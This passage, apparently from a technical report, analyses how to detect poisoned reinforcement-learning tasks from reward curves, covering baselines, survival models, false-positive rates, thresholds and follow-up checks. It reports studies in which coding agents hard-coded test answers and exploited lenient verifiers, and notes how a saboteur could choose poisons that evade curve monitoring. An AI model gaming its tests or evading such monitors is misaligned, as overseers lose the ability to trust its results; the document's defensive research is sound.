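measured pass rate = p × (1 − false-reject rate) + (1 − p) × false-accept rate.

Suppose the 60 poisoned tasks have a true starting pass rate of 0.1%, but the altered verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers. Their measured pass rate is then about 10.1%, so the detector compares them with much easier tasks, for which an early rise is normal. Supplier A therefore appears to have only 740 hard tasks and about 228 alarms, as expected, and the matching hides the poisoning.

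Carelessly written verifiers can also distort the comparison. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit by Rajan in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited programming tasks accepted a wrong solution, and reported pass rates were inflated on tasks with exploitable tests. Better records of the training run would not fix this. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness, no monitor can determine from the training record which accepted answers are right. *ThinkPrior* uses an outside model's attempts to estimate difficulty before training, but these attempts have the same weakness if the supplier's verifier marks them. A developer who matches on starting pass rate therefore needs to check a sample of answers with a verifier that the supplier did not write.

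### Waiting times and unfinished tasks

A starting pass rate is most useful if the developer knows how long clean tasks with that rate usually take to jump. Some tasks have not jumped when the run ends, which can make average waiting times misleading. Zhu and colleagues give a problem an infinite waiting time if the model never solves it in the period studied, which would make the average infinite. *SimHack* uses the length of the run when hacking never becomes common, which would make the average too short.

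Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, treats these cases as censored. The analyst knows only that the wait is longer than the time observed. The central quantity is the hazard,

h(t) = the probability of a jump at time t, given no jump before t.

For reward curves, t should count the rollouts a task has received, because a curriculum may give some tasks far more training than others.

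The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of tasks still waiting by multiplying the shares that survive each period. Suppose that 20 of 100 clean tasks jump within their first 100 rollouts. Another 30 then receive no more training, and 10 of the remaining 50 jump during their next 100 rollouts. The estimated share still waiting after 200 rollouts is

(1 − 20/100) × (1 − 10/50) = 64%.

Counting the 30 censored tasks as if the developer had watched them throughout would give 70%, and leaving them out would give 57%.

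The model can also include difficulty. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does something similar for AI agents, using the step at which an agent first makes a claim that ends its episode. Agents that never do so are censored after 20 steps. The hazard model is

ln(h/(1 − h)) = α(t) + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …,

where α(t) allows the hazard to change over time and the x values describe the experimental conditions. For reward curves, these could be the starting pass rate, the type of task and the group size. Nobody seems to have fitted such a model to the jumps of clean RLVR tasks.

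This baseline mainly removes false alarms caused by late jumps. Suppose half the tasks in a group jump within 100 rollouts. If the hazard were constant, only 0.1% would still be waiting after 1,000 rollouts. If the share still waiting instead fell in proportion to 1/√t after the first 100, where t is the number of rollouts, 16% would still be waiting. In that case the hazard falls over time, but a task that is still waiting always has a 29% chance of jumping before t doubles, so a jump after 1,000 rollouts is not unusual.

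The same flexibility makes poisoning easy to miss. When waiting times have a heavy tail, almost any delay is plausible, so the timing of one task's jump is weak evidence of whether somebody tampered with it. The number of jumps across a whole environment is better evidence. Adding up the hazards of the environment's tasks gives the expected number, and an environment with 30 jumps when the model predicts 12 deserves attention, provided the tasks do not all depend on one skill.

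The calculation assumes that censoring is unrelated to how much longer a task would have waited. A curriculum breaks this assumption if it stops sampling tasks that show no progress. Dropping the slowest tasks makes the baseline predict shorter waits than clean tasks actually have. Chakma and colleagues noticed a related effect in their training runs. Tasks stopped contributing once all their rollouts received the same reward, so the tasks represented late in training could differ from those represented earlier. A developer could avoid the problem by training on a small random sample of tasks at a fixed rate, whatever their progress.

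It also matters whether tasks that show no improvement are slow to improve or unable to. Chen, He and Zhao called a group of hard mathematics problems unlearnable because their success rates stayed low. When Chakma and colleagues trained on these problems again, the average reward rose by about 4.2 percentage points per 100 training steps, compared with 11.2 for the learnable problems. Their setup capped answers at a shorter length than the original did, so the exact rates may not carry over. But the slow improvement supports treating such tasks as censored instead of assuming they will never jump.

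### Events that affect many tasks

The noise, matching and survival models still treat jumps on different tasks as separate events. In real runs, many tasks can jump together because the developer changed the reward or because the model learned a skill that they share. A detector can allow for this by subtracting the average change in a comparison group at the same step:

adjusted change = task's change − average change in comparison group.

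A monitor can also use the developer's log of changes to rewards, verifiers and length limits, and treat a burst of alarms as one event. In the DELTA experiment, rewards on the 742 colour-sequence puzzles jumped together, so grouping the alarms would have left one to investigate instead of roughly 742.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a simple model of why related tasks move together. The language model chooses among strategies that it can use on many prompts. If w_j is the probability of choosing strategy j, and q_xj is the probability that this strategy solves prompt x, then

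success rate on x = Σ w_j q_xj.

If only one strategy solves a family of puzzles, and training raises the probability of using it from 1% to 95%, the success rate on every puzzle in the family can rise at once. The paper also proves that once strategies specialize, any update that raises the average success rate must lower it on some prompt. So if the success rate falls suddenly on a few tasks at the same step as it rises on many others, the fall may be an ordinary side effect of learning.

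Subtracting an average works poorly if an event affects some tasks much more than others. In an example from Yang, raising the maximum response length from about 8,000 tokens to 16,000 reduced the share of responses cut off before they finished from 30.6% to 15.5% for one untrained model, and from 12.2% to 1.9% for a version trained with RLVR. So the effect of the same change depends on how far training has progressed. It also depends on the task, since a longer limit does nothing for short answers. The comparison group should therefore contain tasks with similar response lengths, and ideally similar starting pass rates.

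The choice of comparison group also determines which poisons the detector can find. Suppose somebody alters a verifier shared by all 500 tasks in an environment, and every task's pass rate rises by 60 percentage points. If the comparison group consists of the other tasks in that environment, the adjusted change is zero and the detector misses the poison. Tasks from other suppliers that require the same skill make a better comparison, but they may not exist. Because one poison can affect many tasks at once, the single alarm that replaces a burst still needs a proper check. This applies even when the burst coincides with a logged change, since a saboteur may have chosen that moment.

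### Repeated runs

The most direct baseline is another training run with the same settings. It accounts for the task, the model, the algorithm and the other tasks in the pool without requiring a theory of how they interact. If a task's reward jumps late in every run, a late jump in the newest run is not by itself a reason to suspect that something changed.

There is some evidence that a task's curve repeats across training runs. Besides the run on all 2,048 tasks, Zhou and colleagues trained models separately on two samples of 512 tasks that shared 256. They sorted each curve into one of six types, such as steady rise, near the floor or decline. Agreement on the shared tasks was 0.776, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But these types are broad, so two curves could both count as a steady rise and still jump at quite different times.

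A few repeats also give only a rough idea of how much a clean curve can vary. If six clean runs are interchangeable, the newest has a 2 in 6 chance of producing the earliest or latest jump on a given task. A detector that flagged everything outside the range of five earlier runs would therefore raise an alarm on 33% of clean tasks. Lowering this to 1% would take 199 earlier runs. For a run the size of Beam's, even five repeats would require about 500 million more rollouts.

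If a poisoned task stays in the pool when the run is repeated, the same suspicious curve may appear each time and become part of the baseline. Removing a supplier's tasks before the repeat avoids this, but it also changes the mix of difficulties, which can shift the jumps in the reward curves of the remaining clean tasks.

### Simulated runs

A simulator could provide hundreds of repeats with much less computing. *SimHack* tests this idea for reward hacking. Its 325 real training runs used about 9,000 hours of processing on A100 graphics chips. In the main set of runs, each programming problem named run_tests() as the function that would evaluate the solution, but did not show the function. The model could write its own version and receive the full reward for passing that instead of the real tests.

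The researchers defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks. Onset varies even between runs with the same settings, so the simulator predicts a range of onset times instead of a single step.

For each problem, the simulator stores the probabilities that a rollout will be correct, a hack or something else. A simulated training step works as follows:

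1. The simulator selects the problems scheduled for that step and draws random rollouts from their probabilities.
2. It scores each rollout against the others for the same problem, as GRPO does.
3. It uses these scores to change the probabilities for every problem, including those that were not in the batch.

The researchers fitted the size of these changes to the real runs. A success or a hack on one problem can affect the others, so the simulator accounts for the shared learning that simpler baselines leave out.

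In the main test, the simulator was fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, all with the same settings. It was then used to predict the onset for a model with 4 billion parameters under eight different settings, with 100 simulated runs for each. Each setting also had ten real runs, which were repeatedly split into two sets of five. Using the median onset of one set to predict the median of the other gave an average error of 23.5%, compared with 11.3% for the simulator. The simulator also ranked the eight settings better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67 for the five real runs.

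Part of this advantage comes from the number of runs. A median of five runs is quite noisy, and the comparison between real runs includes this noise twice, while a median of 100 simulated runs barely varies. The simulator was more accurate for six settings, slightly less accurate for one, and tied with zero error for another. The tie may only mean that hacking never became common before the run ended, since *SimHack* then records the last step as the onset. The simulator was only slightly more accurate overall for the 20th percentile of onset times, which estimates how early hacking might begin.

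*SimHack* reports that the ten smaller runs took about 133 hours on one A100 chip, compared with about 49 hours for each run of the larger model. The 133 hours exclude the time spent estimating the starting probabilities, which required 1,024 rollouts on each of 992 problems. That is about a million rollouts, the number generated by 17 average training runs in the dataset, although sampling without training takes less compute. A developer needs to do this sampling only once per starting model and can then simulate many training schedules. The researchers designed orderings of the problems by hand and used the simulator's predictions to select four. In real training, these four delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary orderings.

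Nobody has tested the simulator as a baseline for clean learning. It could plausibly serve as one, because it already tracks correct answers as well as hacks. But the onset of hacking is an average over all problems, and a detector would need to predict jumps on individual tasks. In the runs with the larger model, each problem came up only about three times on average. The simulator also learns from the runs the developer gives it, so any poison in those runs would become part of its baseline for normal training.

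Zhou and colleagues tested a method that takes less compute and may avoid this problem. They trained a model on 512 of their 2,048 tasks and used it to estimate the late pass rates of all 2,048. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.876 with the late pass rates in the full run. Much of this correlation may be due to easy tasks staying easy, since it compares pass rates and not improvements. Even so, a developer could train on a small set of trusted tasks and compare the resulting pass rates on a supplier's tasks with those from the full run. A poisoned task whose pass rate rose only when the model trained on it would stand out, but so would a clean task that had little in common with the trusted ones.

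## Measuring the false-positive rate and setting the threshold

After choosing a baseline, a developer still has to measure how often the detector raises alarms on clean tasks. Nobody appears to have published a false-positive rate for a poison detector, or any other reward-anomaly detector, on clean RLVR curves.

The nearest figure comes from Shihab and colleagues' detector for reward hacking in games and simulated robots. They report its precision (78.4%) and detection rate (81.7%) but not its false-positive rate, which can be calculated from those two figures and the share of hacked episodes. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found hacking in 21.3% of them, or about 459. If both reported percentages apply to the whole labelled set, the detector caught about 375 of these and raised about 103 false alarms on the other 1,697 episodes, a false-positive rate of 6.1%. If only 0.2% of episodes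 were hacked, the same detector would have a precision of 2.6%.

Other detectors look at what the model does instead of its reward curve. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports false-positive rates for methods that judge individual programming solutions, based on a manual review of every flagged problem. *RH-Detect* (2026) compares language models that read transcripts for signs of reward hacking, and *BehaviorGuard* (2026) looks for backdoors in game-playing agents. Both measure success by AUC, the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random clean one, and *BehaviorGuard* reports values above 0.90 on Atari games. AUC is a poor guide when bad cases are rare. If clean and bad scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.90 would catch only about 10% of bad cases at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

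### Choosing the unit

The developer first has to decide what the false-positive rate is a rate of. A detector checks each task many times, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. If the rate per check is f and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in k checks is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

The table uses f = 0.1% and 12 checks per task, about the number of groups per task in the earlier estimate for Beam.

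| Clean unit | Checks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 1 | 0.1% |
| One task | 12 | 1.2% |
| An environment of 500 tasks | 6,000 | 99.8% |
| A run of a million tasks | 12 million | practically 100%, with about 12,000 alarms expected |

In the earlier example with 4 poisoned environments among 2,000, half the alarms were correct only if the false-positive rate was 0.16% per environment. If each environment gets 6,000 independent checks, achieving that rate would require a false-positive rate of about 1 in 3.7 million per check.

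Real checks are not independent. If all 6,000 checks in an environment always gave the same result, the environment's false-positive rate would be 0.1% instead of 99.8%. The rate per check is therefore a poor guide to the rate per environment. It is better to give each task or environment a single score and measure that score's false-positive rate directly. A task's score could be the highest it reaches over the whole run, and an environment's could be the number of its tasks that exceed some level.

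The false-positive rate is usually best measured per unit on which the developer would act. If an alarm leads to an audit of a supplier's environment, the rate per environment determines the number of unnecessary audits. Reviewers also stop trusting a detector that raises too many alarms. Umsonst, Ruths and Sandberg (2021), in *Finite sample guarantees for quantile estimation*, cite a survey of 460 anaesthetists who had deliberately switched off an alarm device; 68.2% gave too many false alarms as a reason.

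### Collecting clean curves

To measure a false-positive rate, the developer needs the curves of tasks that nobody has tampered with. If the detector raises no alarms on n independent clean tasks, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

Zero alarms on 300 clean tasks only shows that the false-positive rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000 clean tasks with no alarms. If the detector raises three alarms on 3,000 clean tasks, the estimate is 0.1%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.29%.

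The requirement is much harder to meet for environments. Showing a rate below 0.16% would take about 1,870 clean environments without an alarm, and *Avalon-M1*'s run had only 147 environments. Even if all of them were clean and none raised an alarm, the upper limit on the rate would be 2.0%.

These figures also assume that the clean sample resembles the tasks the detector will monitor. A false-positive rate measured on mathematics problems is weak evidence about the rate on cloned spreadsheets. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which tests verifiers on generated answers, similarly cautions that a measured rate of zero false accepts applies only to the cases generated.

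Tasks that jump together provide less evidence than their number suggests. If tasks come in clusters of size m, and r is the correlation between the alarms of two tasks in the same cluster, the effective number of tasks is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

If false alarms within an environment have a correlation of 0.01, 3,000 clean tasks split evenly across six environments are equivalent to about 500 independent tasks. At a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to only about 59, and zero alarms would show only that the false-positive rate is below about 5%. The 742 DELTA puzzles, whose reward curves jumped together, might count as little more than one task. Adding unrelated environments therefore helps a developer more than adding tasks to the same ones.

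An archive of earlier runs is the obvious source of clean curves, but it may contain unnoticed faults. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) reports a check of 300 accepted code changes sampled from training runs that the researchers labelled "Clean". They found that 87 (29%) were wrong, confirmed 97 as correct, and could not settle the other 116. The tests also rejected good work. On 142 tasks with faulty tests, 19.5% of the attempts that had received no reward passed once the researchers disabled the faulty parts.

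These faults do not make a task poisoned, so its curve can stay in the sample. But they show that a "clean" label guarantees little. The training record can't show whether the label is correct, and according to *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, adding the model's weights and gradients would not help.

A few undiscovered poisoned tasks could do more damage. Suppose an archive of 3,000 curves includes six poisoned ones, and these score highest. A developer who wants a false-positive rate of 0.1% sets the threshold so that three curves exceed it. The threshold falls in the middle of the poisoned scores, so the detector would miss about half of similar poisoned tasks. The developer should investigate the highest-scoring curves before using them to set the threshold, and remove only those with independent evidence of tampering. Removing every odd curve would make the baseline too narrow, as in the office-network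 example.

Clean curves also go out of date when the model or the training recipe changes. The earlier rule that flagged a jump after a plateau raised about 87 false alarms per 1,000 clean tasks in the illustrative pool. By the same calculation, doubling the learning rate would reduce that to about 63. Halving it would eliminate the false alarms, because the climb from 10% to 90% would take 54 time units and the rule only flags climbs of up to 30. The rule would then also miss any poisoned task that the model learned equally slowly, so the lower false-alarm rate would not make it a better detector.

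### Setting the threshold

The simplest way to set the threshold from a set of clean scores is to use an empirical quantile. For a false-positive rate of 1% with 3,000 clean curves, the developer sorts their scores and sets the threshold at the 2,970th, so that 30 scores lie above it. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

One of Shihab and colleagues' detectors sets its threshold at the 90th percentile of the scores in its training data. About 10% of similar episodes would exceed that threshold, however well the score separated hacked episodes from clean ones.

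The true false-positive rate of such a threshold depends on which clean curves happened to be sampled. Umsonst and colleagues use a standard result to describe this uncertainty. If N independent scores come from the same continuous distribution, even a heavy-tailed one, the true share of clean scores below the mth smallest follows a Beta(m, N + 1 − m) distribution, with a mean of m/(N + 1).

They then calculate how many scores a developer needs for the true rate to be close to the target with 95% probability. For a target of 5%, within 1 percentage point, their best method requires 2,180 scores. An older method, which controls the error over the whole distribution instead of at one threshold, requires more than 18,000. Their formula gives about 2,300 clean tasks for a target of 1%, within 0.5 percentage points, and about 23,000 for a target of 0.1%, within 0.05 points.

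Umsonst and colleagues tested the guarantee in simulations. With a very heavy-tailed distribution, 2.4% of the thresholds had a false-positive rate outside the intended range, fewer than the 5% allowed. But when they used consecutive outputs of a CUSUM detector as the scores, the strong correlation between them broke the guarantee, and 34.1% of the thresholds had a rate outside the range.

In an experiment with two electric heaters, researchers reduced the correlation between scores by choosing them at random from a long recording, so that few were close together in time. With a 5% target, 4.64% of the resulting thresholds were outside the range. Choosing tasks at random from one training run would help less, because tasks that share a skill would still jump together. The developer needs curves from different environments and, if possible, different runs.

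Reward scores often have ties, which the assumption of a continuous distribution rules out. If the detector raises an alarm only when a score is strictly above the threshold, ties can only lower the false-positive rate. The rate may fall well below the target, and the detector may then miss more poisoned tasks.

#### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value compares the new curve directly with the n clean ones:

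p = (1 + number of clean scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1).

If the new curve is clean and interchangeable with the others, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The chance that p is at most 1% is therefore no more than 1%. A developer can compute p within a difficulty band to compare hard tasks only with other hard tasks.

The lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of clean curves, and it occurs when the new curve scores higher than all of them. However extreme the new curve is, its p-value can't fall below 0.33% with 300 clean curves or 0.033% with 3,000. This is a serious limit when the detector monitors many tasks. The simplest correction for testing a million tasks at once, which divides a 5% error rate by a million, would require about 20 million clean curves.

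The guarantee is also an average over all the clean samples the developer might have collected. If the detector raises an alarm only when a score exceeds all 300 clean scores, the average false-positive rate is 0.33%. But under the Beta distribution, the true rate is above 1% in one sample out of 20. That variation matters to a developer who will use the same sample for months.

#### Extreme-value fits

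An extreme-value fit estimates how often scores would exceed levels that nobody has yet observed. For many distributions, the scores above a high level u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the heaviness of the tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with exponent 1/ξ. If it is zero, the formula becomes an exponential, and if it is negative, the scores have a maximum.

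Suppose 150 of 3,000 clean scores, or 5%, are above u, and the fit gives a power law with an exponent of 1.5. For a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the threshold would be

u × (5% / 0.01%)^(1/1.5) = 63u.

The standard error of the exponent is about 1.5/√150, or 0.12, so the true exponent could plausibly be anywhere from 1.26 to 1.74. The false-positive rate at 63u would then be between about 0.004% and 0.027%. The real uncertainty is larger, because this range assumes that the power law continues far beyond the data.

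There are good reasons to doubt that reward-curve scores follow a power law beyond the fitted range. If the score is a waiting time and u is 500 rollouts, the threshold is over 31,000 rollouts. Almost no task receives that many, so the detector would almost never raise an alarm. A capped score, such as *Avalon-M1*'s, can't follow a power law beyond its cap. The rarest scores may also have a different cause from the ones in the fit. For example, a sample of ordinary late jumps contains no information about what happens when a developer raises the length limit.

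| Method | Lowest false-positive rate with 3,000 independent clean curves | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical quantile | Can show a rate below about 0.1% | The rate of this particular threshold, with a stated confidence |
| Conformal p-value | 0.033% | The average rate over possible clean samples |
| Extreme-value fit | No fixed limit | Nothing beyond the data unless the tail keeps its fitted shape |

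For most developers, the empirical quantile is the best choice because it supports a statement about the threshold in use. If the required false-positive rate is too low to estimate from the available clean curves, scoring whole environments is safer than extrapolating because it leaves fewer units to test. An extreme-value fit can still help rank alarms.

### Monitoring throughout a run

A threshold for finished curves gives a warning only at the end of training. To catch a poisoned task earlier, the detector has to check the curve repeatedly without accumulating false alarms. Change-point methods, which are designed for this, compare the average reward before and after each possible change and raise an alarm when the difference is too large to be noise.

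Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy (2023), in *Online Heavy-tailed Change-point detection*, developed a change-point detector that works with heavy-tailed data. It estimates each mean step by step and limits how far a single extreme value can move the estimate. It restarts after each alarm, and the probability of another alarm before a real change is at most δ, a level the developer chooses. The paper describes this as controlling the false-positive rate, but defines that rate as the expected share of alarms that are false, which is closer to one minus precision. The proof assumes that the observations are independent, that their variance has a known upper limit, and that their mean lies in a known range and stays constant between changes.

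In their simulations, the mean changed three times over 1,600 observations. They took the difference between the detected and true numbers of changes at each observation, then summed these differences. With heavy-tailed data and changes of size 1, their method had a median total of 296, compared with 19,913 for an older method designed for light tails. The older method's count of changes was therefore about 12 too high on average.

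The protection delays detection when the data do not need it. If a method detects all three changes and raises no false alarms, its average delay is its total divided by three. On normally distributed data, that average is about 91 observations for the new method and 21 for the older one. On pass-or-fail data whose success rate switched between 85% and 15%, it is about 172 for the new method and 8 for one designed for such data. For a task with groups of eight, 172 rollouts would take more than 21 visits, but the average task in *Avalon-M1*'s run came up fewer than six times.

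These delays come from a version with smaller constants than the proof requires, so the proven guarantee does not cover it. With the original constants and δ = 5%, the formula needs about 90 groups of eight before a jump and 90 after it, even if the pass rate goes from 0% to 100%.

The method in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the probability of ever raising an alarm when the mean never changes. This probability is at most α, however long monitoring continues. The method also tolerates arbitrary observations if they make up less than 9% of the data, but the developer has to specify their proportion and how heavy the tails are.

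For a moderate change of size κ after Δ observations, the delay is of order

κ⁻² × ln(Δ/α).

A change half as large therefore takes four times as long to detect. Lowering the false-alarm level α has a smaller effect on the delay. With Δ = 100, dividing an α of 5% by a million, as the simple correction for a million tasks would require, makes the delay only about 2.8 times as long.

Tang and colleagues prove that no method can reliably detect a change that is too small compared with the share of arbitrary observations, or that comes too early to establish the previous average. If a task's pass rate jumps on its second visit, there is only one earlier visit to compare it with. If infrastructure faults could corrupt 5% of a task's results, a poison that raised its pass rate by 3 percentage points could go undetected indefinitely.

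Neither method solves the main problem with clean reward curves, which is that waiting times have a heavy tail across tasks. The methods would monitor pass rates, which are bounded, and they do not model waiting times. They also assume that a clean task's mean pass rate stays constant, so their guarantees cover only false alarms caused by noise. Like a CUSUM with a fixed baseline, they raise an alarm when the model masters a clean task.

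A developer could instead monitor the difference between the pass rate and a baseline's prediction, so that improvement the baseline predicts would not register as a change. But the prediction is never perfect, and a method that detects small lasting changes will eventually detect the baseline's errors. The differences are also unlikely to be independent, because consecutive results on a task come from closely related versions of the model. The formal guarantee would then no longer apply, and the developer would still have to measure the false-positive rate on clean runs.

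#### Robust control charts

Factories face a similar trade-off with control charts, which plot measurements and raise an alarm when they drift from a target. Dohnal (2019), in *Robust Adaptive Control Charts*, simulated several types of chart using samples of five measurements. He set each chart to raise a false alarm about once in 500 samples on normal data, then replaced 6% of the measurements with ones that had 2.5 times the usual standard deviation. The table also gives the average number of samples each chart needed to detect a shift of 0.5 in normal data.

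| Chart | Samples between false alarms, normal data | With 6% contamination | Samples to detect a shift of 0.5, normal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chart of means | 500 | 87 | 41.5 |
| Ordinary chart of medians | 500 | 265 | 69.6 |
| CUSUM of means | 501 | 265 | 9.9 |
| CUSUM of medians | 502 | 430 | 13.1 |
| Adaptive CUSUM of medians | 504 | 466 | 11.7 |

Using medians made the CUSUM much less sensitive to contamination, but detecting the shift took about a third longer. The adaptive version removed part of that delay by tightening its limits when several results in a row fell on the same side of the target.

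Median charts and adaptive charts do not transfer easily to reward curves. The median of eight pass-or-fail rewards is zero until at least four attempts succeed, so a median chart would not show a rise from no successes to three. A clean task that the model is learning produces a run of results on the same side of its old average, which would make an adaptive chart tighten its limits and raise more false alarms on such tasks.

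### Testing the detector

The threshold needs to be tested on clean runs that were not used to set it, since the detector may raise far more alarms than expected, as it did on the office network that Bridges and colleagues monitored. Holding back some tasks from the original run is not enough, because a single event in that run may have affected both the tasks used to set the threshold and those held back.

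The comparison should be separate for each difficulty band, since errors in different bands can cancel out in the total. In this invented example, the target false-positive rate is 1% per task.

| Starting pass rate | Clean tasks in the held-out run | Expected false alarms | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 30% | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 5% to 30% | 1,000 | 10 | 4 |
| Below 5% | 1,000 | 10 | 25 |
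| All tasks | 3,000 | 30 | 30 |

The total number of alarms matches the expected number exactly, but the hardest tasks raise two and a half times as many as expected. If the tasks were independent, chance would produce 25 or more alarms in that band less than once in 10,000 tests. A developer who corrects the threshold after seeing this result needs to test the new threshold on another clean run. Simulated runs like those *SimHack* produces could reduce the cost of testing once someone has validated them on clean tasks.

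Clean runs can't show whether the detector catches anything, since a detector that never raises an alarm has a false-positive rate of zero. To measure the detection rate, the developer can plant known faults in copies of clean tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) offers a framework for adding hacks to existing environments so that a program can tell with certainty whether the model has used them. A separate run is best for this, because what the model learns from a planted fault could change the reward curves of the clean tasks.

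A planted fault affects the curve only if the model finds it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes experiments on arithmetic tasks in which a feature of the answer triggered a false accept. When the trigger was the word "python", the model's true success rate fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the fault. When the trigger was "Certainly" at the start of the answer, the rate levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how often the model initially used the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger brought.

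The developer should therefore count unexploited faults separately. Wang and colleagues planted eight biases, and the model exploited six of them. They then tested several detectors on those six runs, including an AI agent that searches the training logs for changes in the model's answers. The agent found hacking in all six, while two simpler monitors, which examined the model's reasoning step by step, each missed three. Six detections out of six only show, with 95% confidence, that the detection rate is above about 61%. Showing that it is above 90% would require 29 detections out of 29.

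The detectors also estimated when hacking began. The better version of the agent was off by an average of 20 training steps, but one general-purpose coding agent put the start at step 158 in a run where the researchers' own measure put it at step 460. A live monitor that raised an alarm at step 158 would have done so about 300 steps before there was measurable hacking. All six runs contained hacking, however, so we can't tell from this test how often any of these detectors would raise an alarm on a clean run.

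Testing on planted faults probably also makes a detector look better than it is. Developers tend to plant faults that a model can exploit for easy reward, and these change the curve. A saboteur who knows about the monitoring has reason to choose a poison that leaves the curve unchanged, as the backdoors of Guo and colleagues nearly did. The planted set should therefore include some faults that have little effect on the pass rate, even though the detector will miss most of them.

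## Checking an alarm and weighing the cost of a mistake

Even a well-tested threshold produces some false alarms, and looking more closely at the same reward curve rarely shows which alarms are false. A useful follow-up check uses information that the training run did not produce, such as new tests or a person's judgement of the answers. These checks are sometimes wrong too, and acting on an alarm has a downside whether or not the alarm is right.

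### What the training record cannot show

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* considers a monitor with access to the complete training record, which includes every prompt, response and reward, and the model's weights and gradients. The paper assumes that the verifier never changes and never rejects a correct answer, so its only possible mistake is a false accept. It also assumes that the record contains no other information about which answers are correct.

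Proposition 4.1 compares two cases with the same prompts, verifier, starting model and training algorithm. In one, every answer the verifier accepts is correct, and in the other, some accepted answers are wrong. If the random choices are also the same, both runs draw the same prompt and produce the same response, and the verifier gives it the same reward. The weights then change in the same way, so the next step also starts from identical models. Because the two records stay identical, a monitor that reads them raises an alarm in both cases or in neither, and its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. Setting d equal to f in the earlier formula gives a precision of π, the share that was bad to begin with, so the alarm provides no information.

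Proposition 4.2 covers the case where the developer already knows some accepted answers are wrong and wants to find them. For any labelling of the accepted answers as right or wrong, the opposite labelling fits the record equally well. The monitor gives the same verdict on an answer under both labellings, so it must be wrong under one of them. Guessing at random doesn't help, because the chance of error is still at least 50% under one of the two labellings.

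Suppose the verifier in the earlier counting task carelessly accepts any number within one of the correct answer, 71. The model can then earn full reward by always answering 72. The rewards, weights and gradients do not show that 72 is wrong, but anyone who does the arithmetic can see it. The paper therefore notes that its results do not mean every monitor fails on every task, because knowledge of the task can rule out some of the labellings.

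The propositions also don't rule out reward-curve monitoring entirely, because they assume a fixed verifier. A saboteur who alters the verifier changes the rewards, so the clean and poisoned versions of a task can have different curves. A detector with clean curves for comparison can then do better than chance, but the record still doesn't show whether the answers behind a jump are right.

An experiment in the same paper shows that a reward curve can look good even when most of the model's answers are wrong. Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of its answers were correct.

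A quiet curve does not clear a task either, since a poison like that of Guo and colleagues can leave training performance almost unchanged.

### New tests and known answers

For a programming task, the simplest new information is a set of tests that the model has never seen. *EvilGenie* measured how well such held-out tests separate honest solutions from hacks. It gave difficult programming problems to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. The agents could read most of the test cases and edit the test files. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and flagged any solution that passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one.

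On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, this method flagged nine solutions. Two contained hard-coded answers to the visible tests, and three used heuristics, shortcuts that work on many inputs but don't solve the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that each failed only one hidden test. About 262 honest solutions passed all the visible tests, so the false-positive rate was about 1.5%.

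The hidden tests also missed three of Claude Code's bad heuristic solutions, because the original test cases covered the problem poorly. Hidden tests from the same source are likely to have the same gaps, so a developer should not rely on extra tests from the supplier under suspicion.

Nine further problems had faulty tests, many of which accepted only one of several valid answers. Codex hard-coded test answers on four of these nine problems but on only one of the other 145. A hack is therefore good evidence that a task is flawed, but weak evidence that somebody sabotaged it.

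*EvilGenie* also used language models to judge the code. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one of roughly 255 honest solutions by Codex and Claude Code, apparently because the code contained an adjustable parameter. This is a false-positive rate of about 0.4%, but with only one error the true rate could be as high as about 2%. GPT-5 missed no known hack on these problems, but people reviewed only the flagged solutions and a sample of the rest, so some hacks may have gone unnoticed.

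A developer can also test the verifier. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026) describes how the Accio Team trained Occamy-1.0, a model for long office tasks such as updating customer records. Before admitting a task, the team runs a reference solution to confirm that the task is possible, because impossible tasks and very hard ones can both produce low scores. It also runs deliberately bad attempts to check that the verifier gives them lower grades. These attempts can expose a verifier that accepts almost anything, but they can't expose one that wrongly accepts only answers the team didn't think to test.

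The remaining option is to have people check a random sample of accepted answers. In the digit experiment, about 98% of the accepted answers were wrong at the end of training, so checking one or two would almost certainly have exposed the problem. If only 5% are wrong, a reviewer needs to check 59 for a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong answer. Reviewers also can't always decide whether an answer is correct, as the earlier check of accepted code changes showed.

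### Reading attempts from before and after the jump

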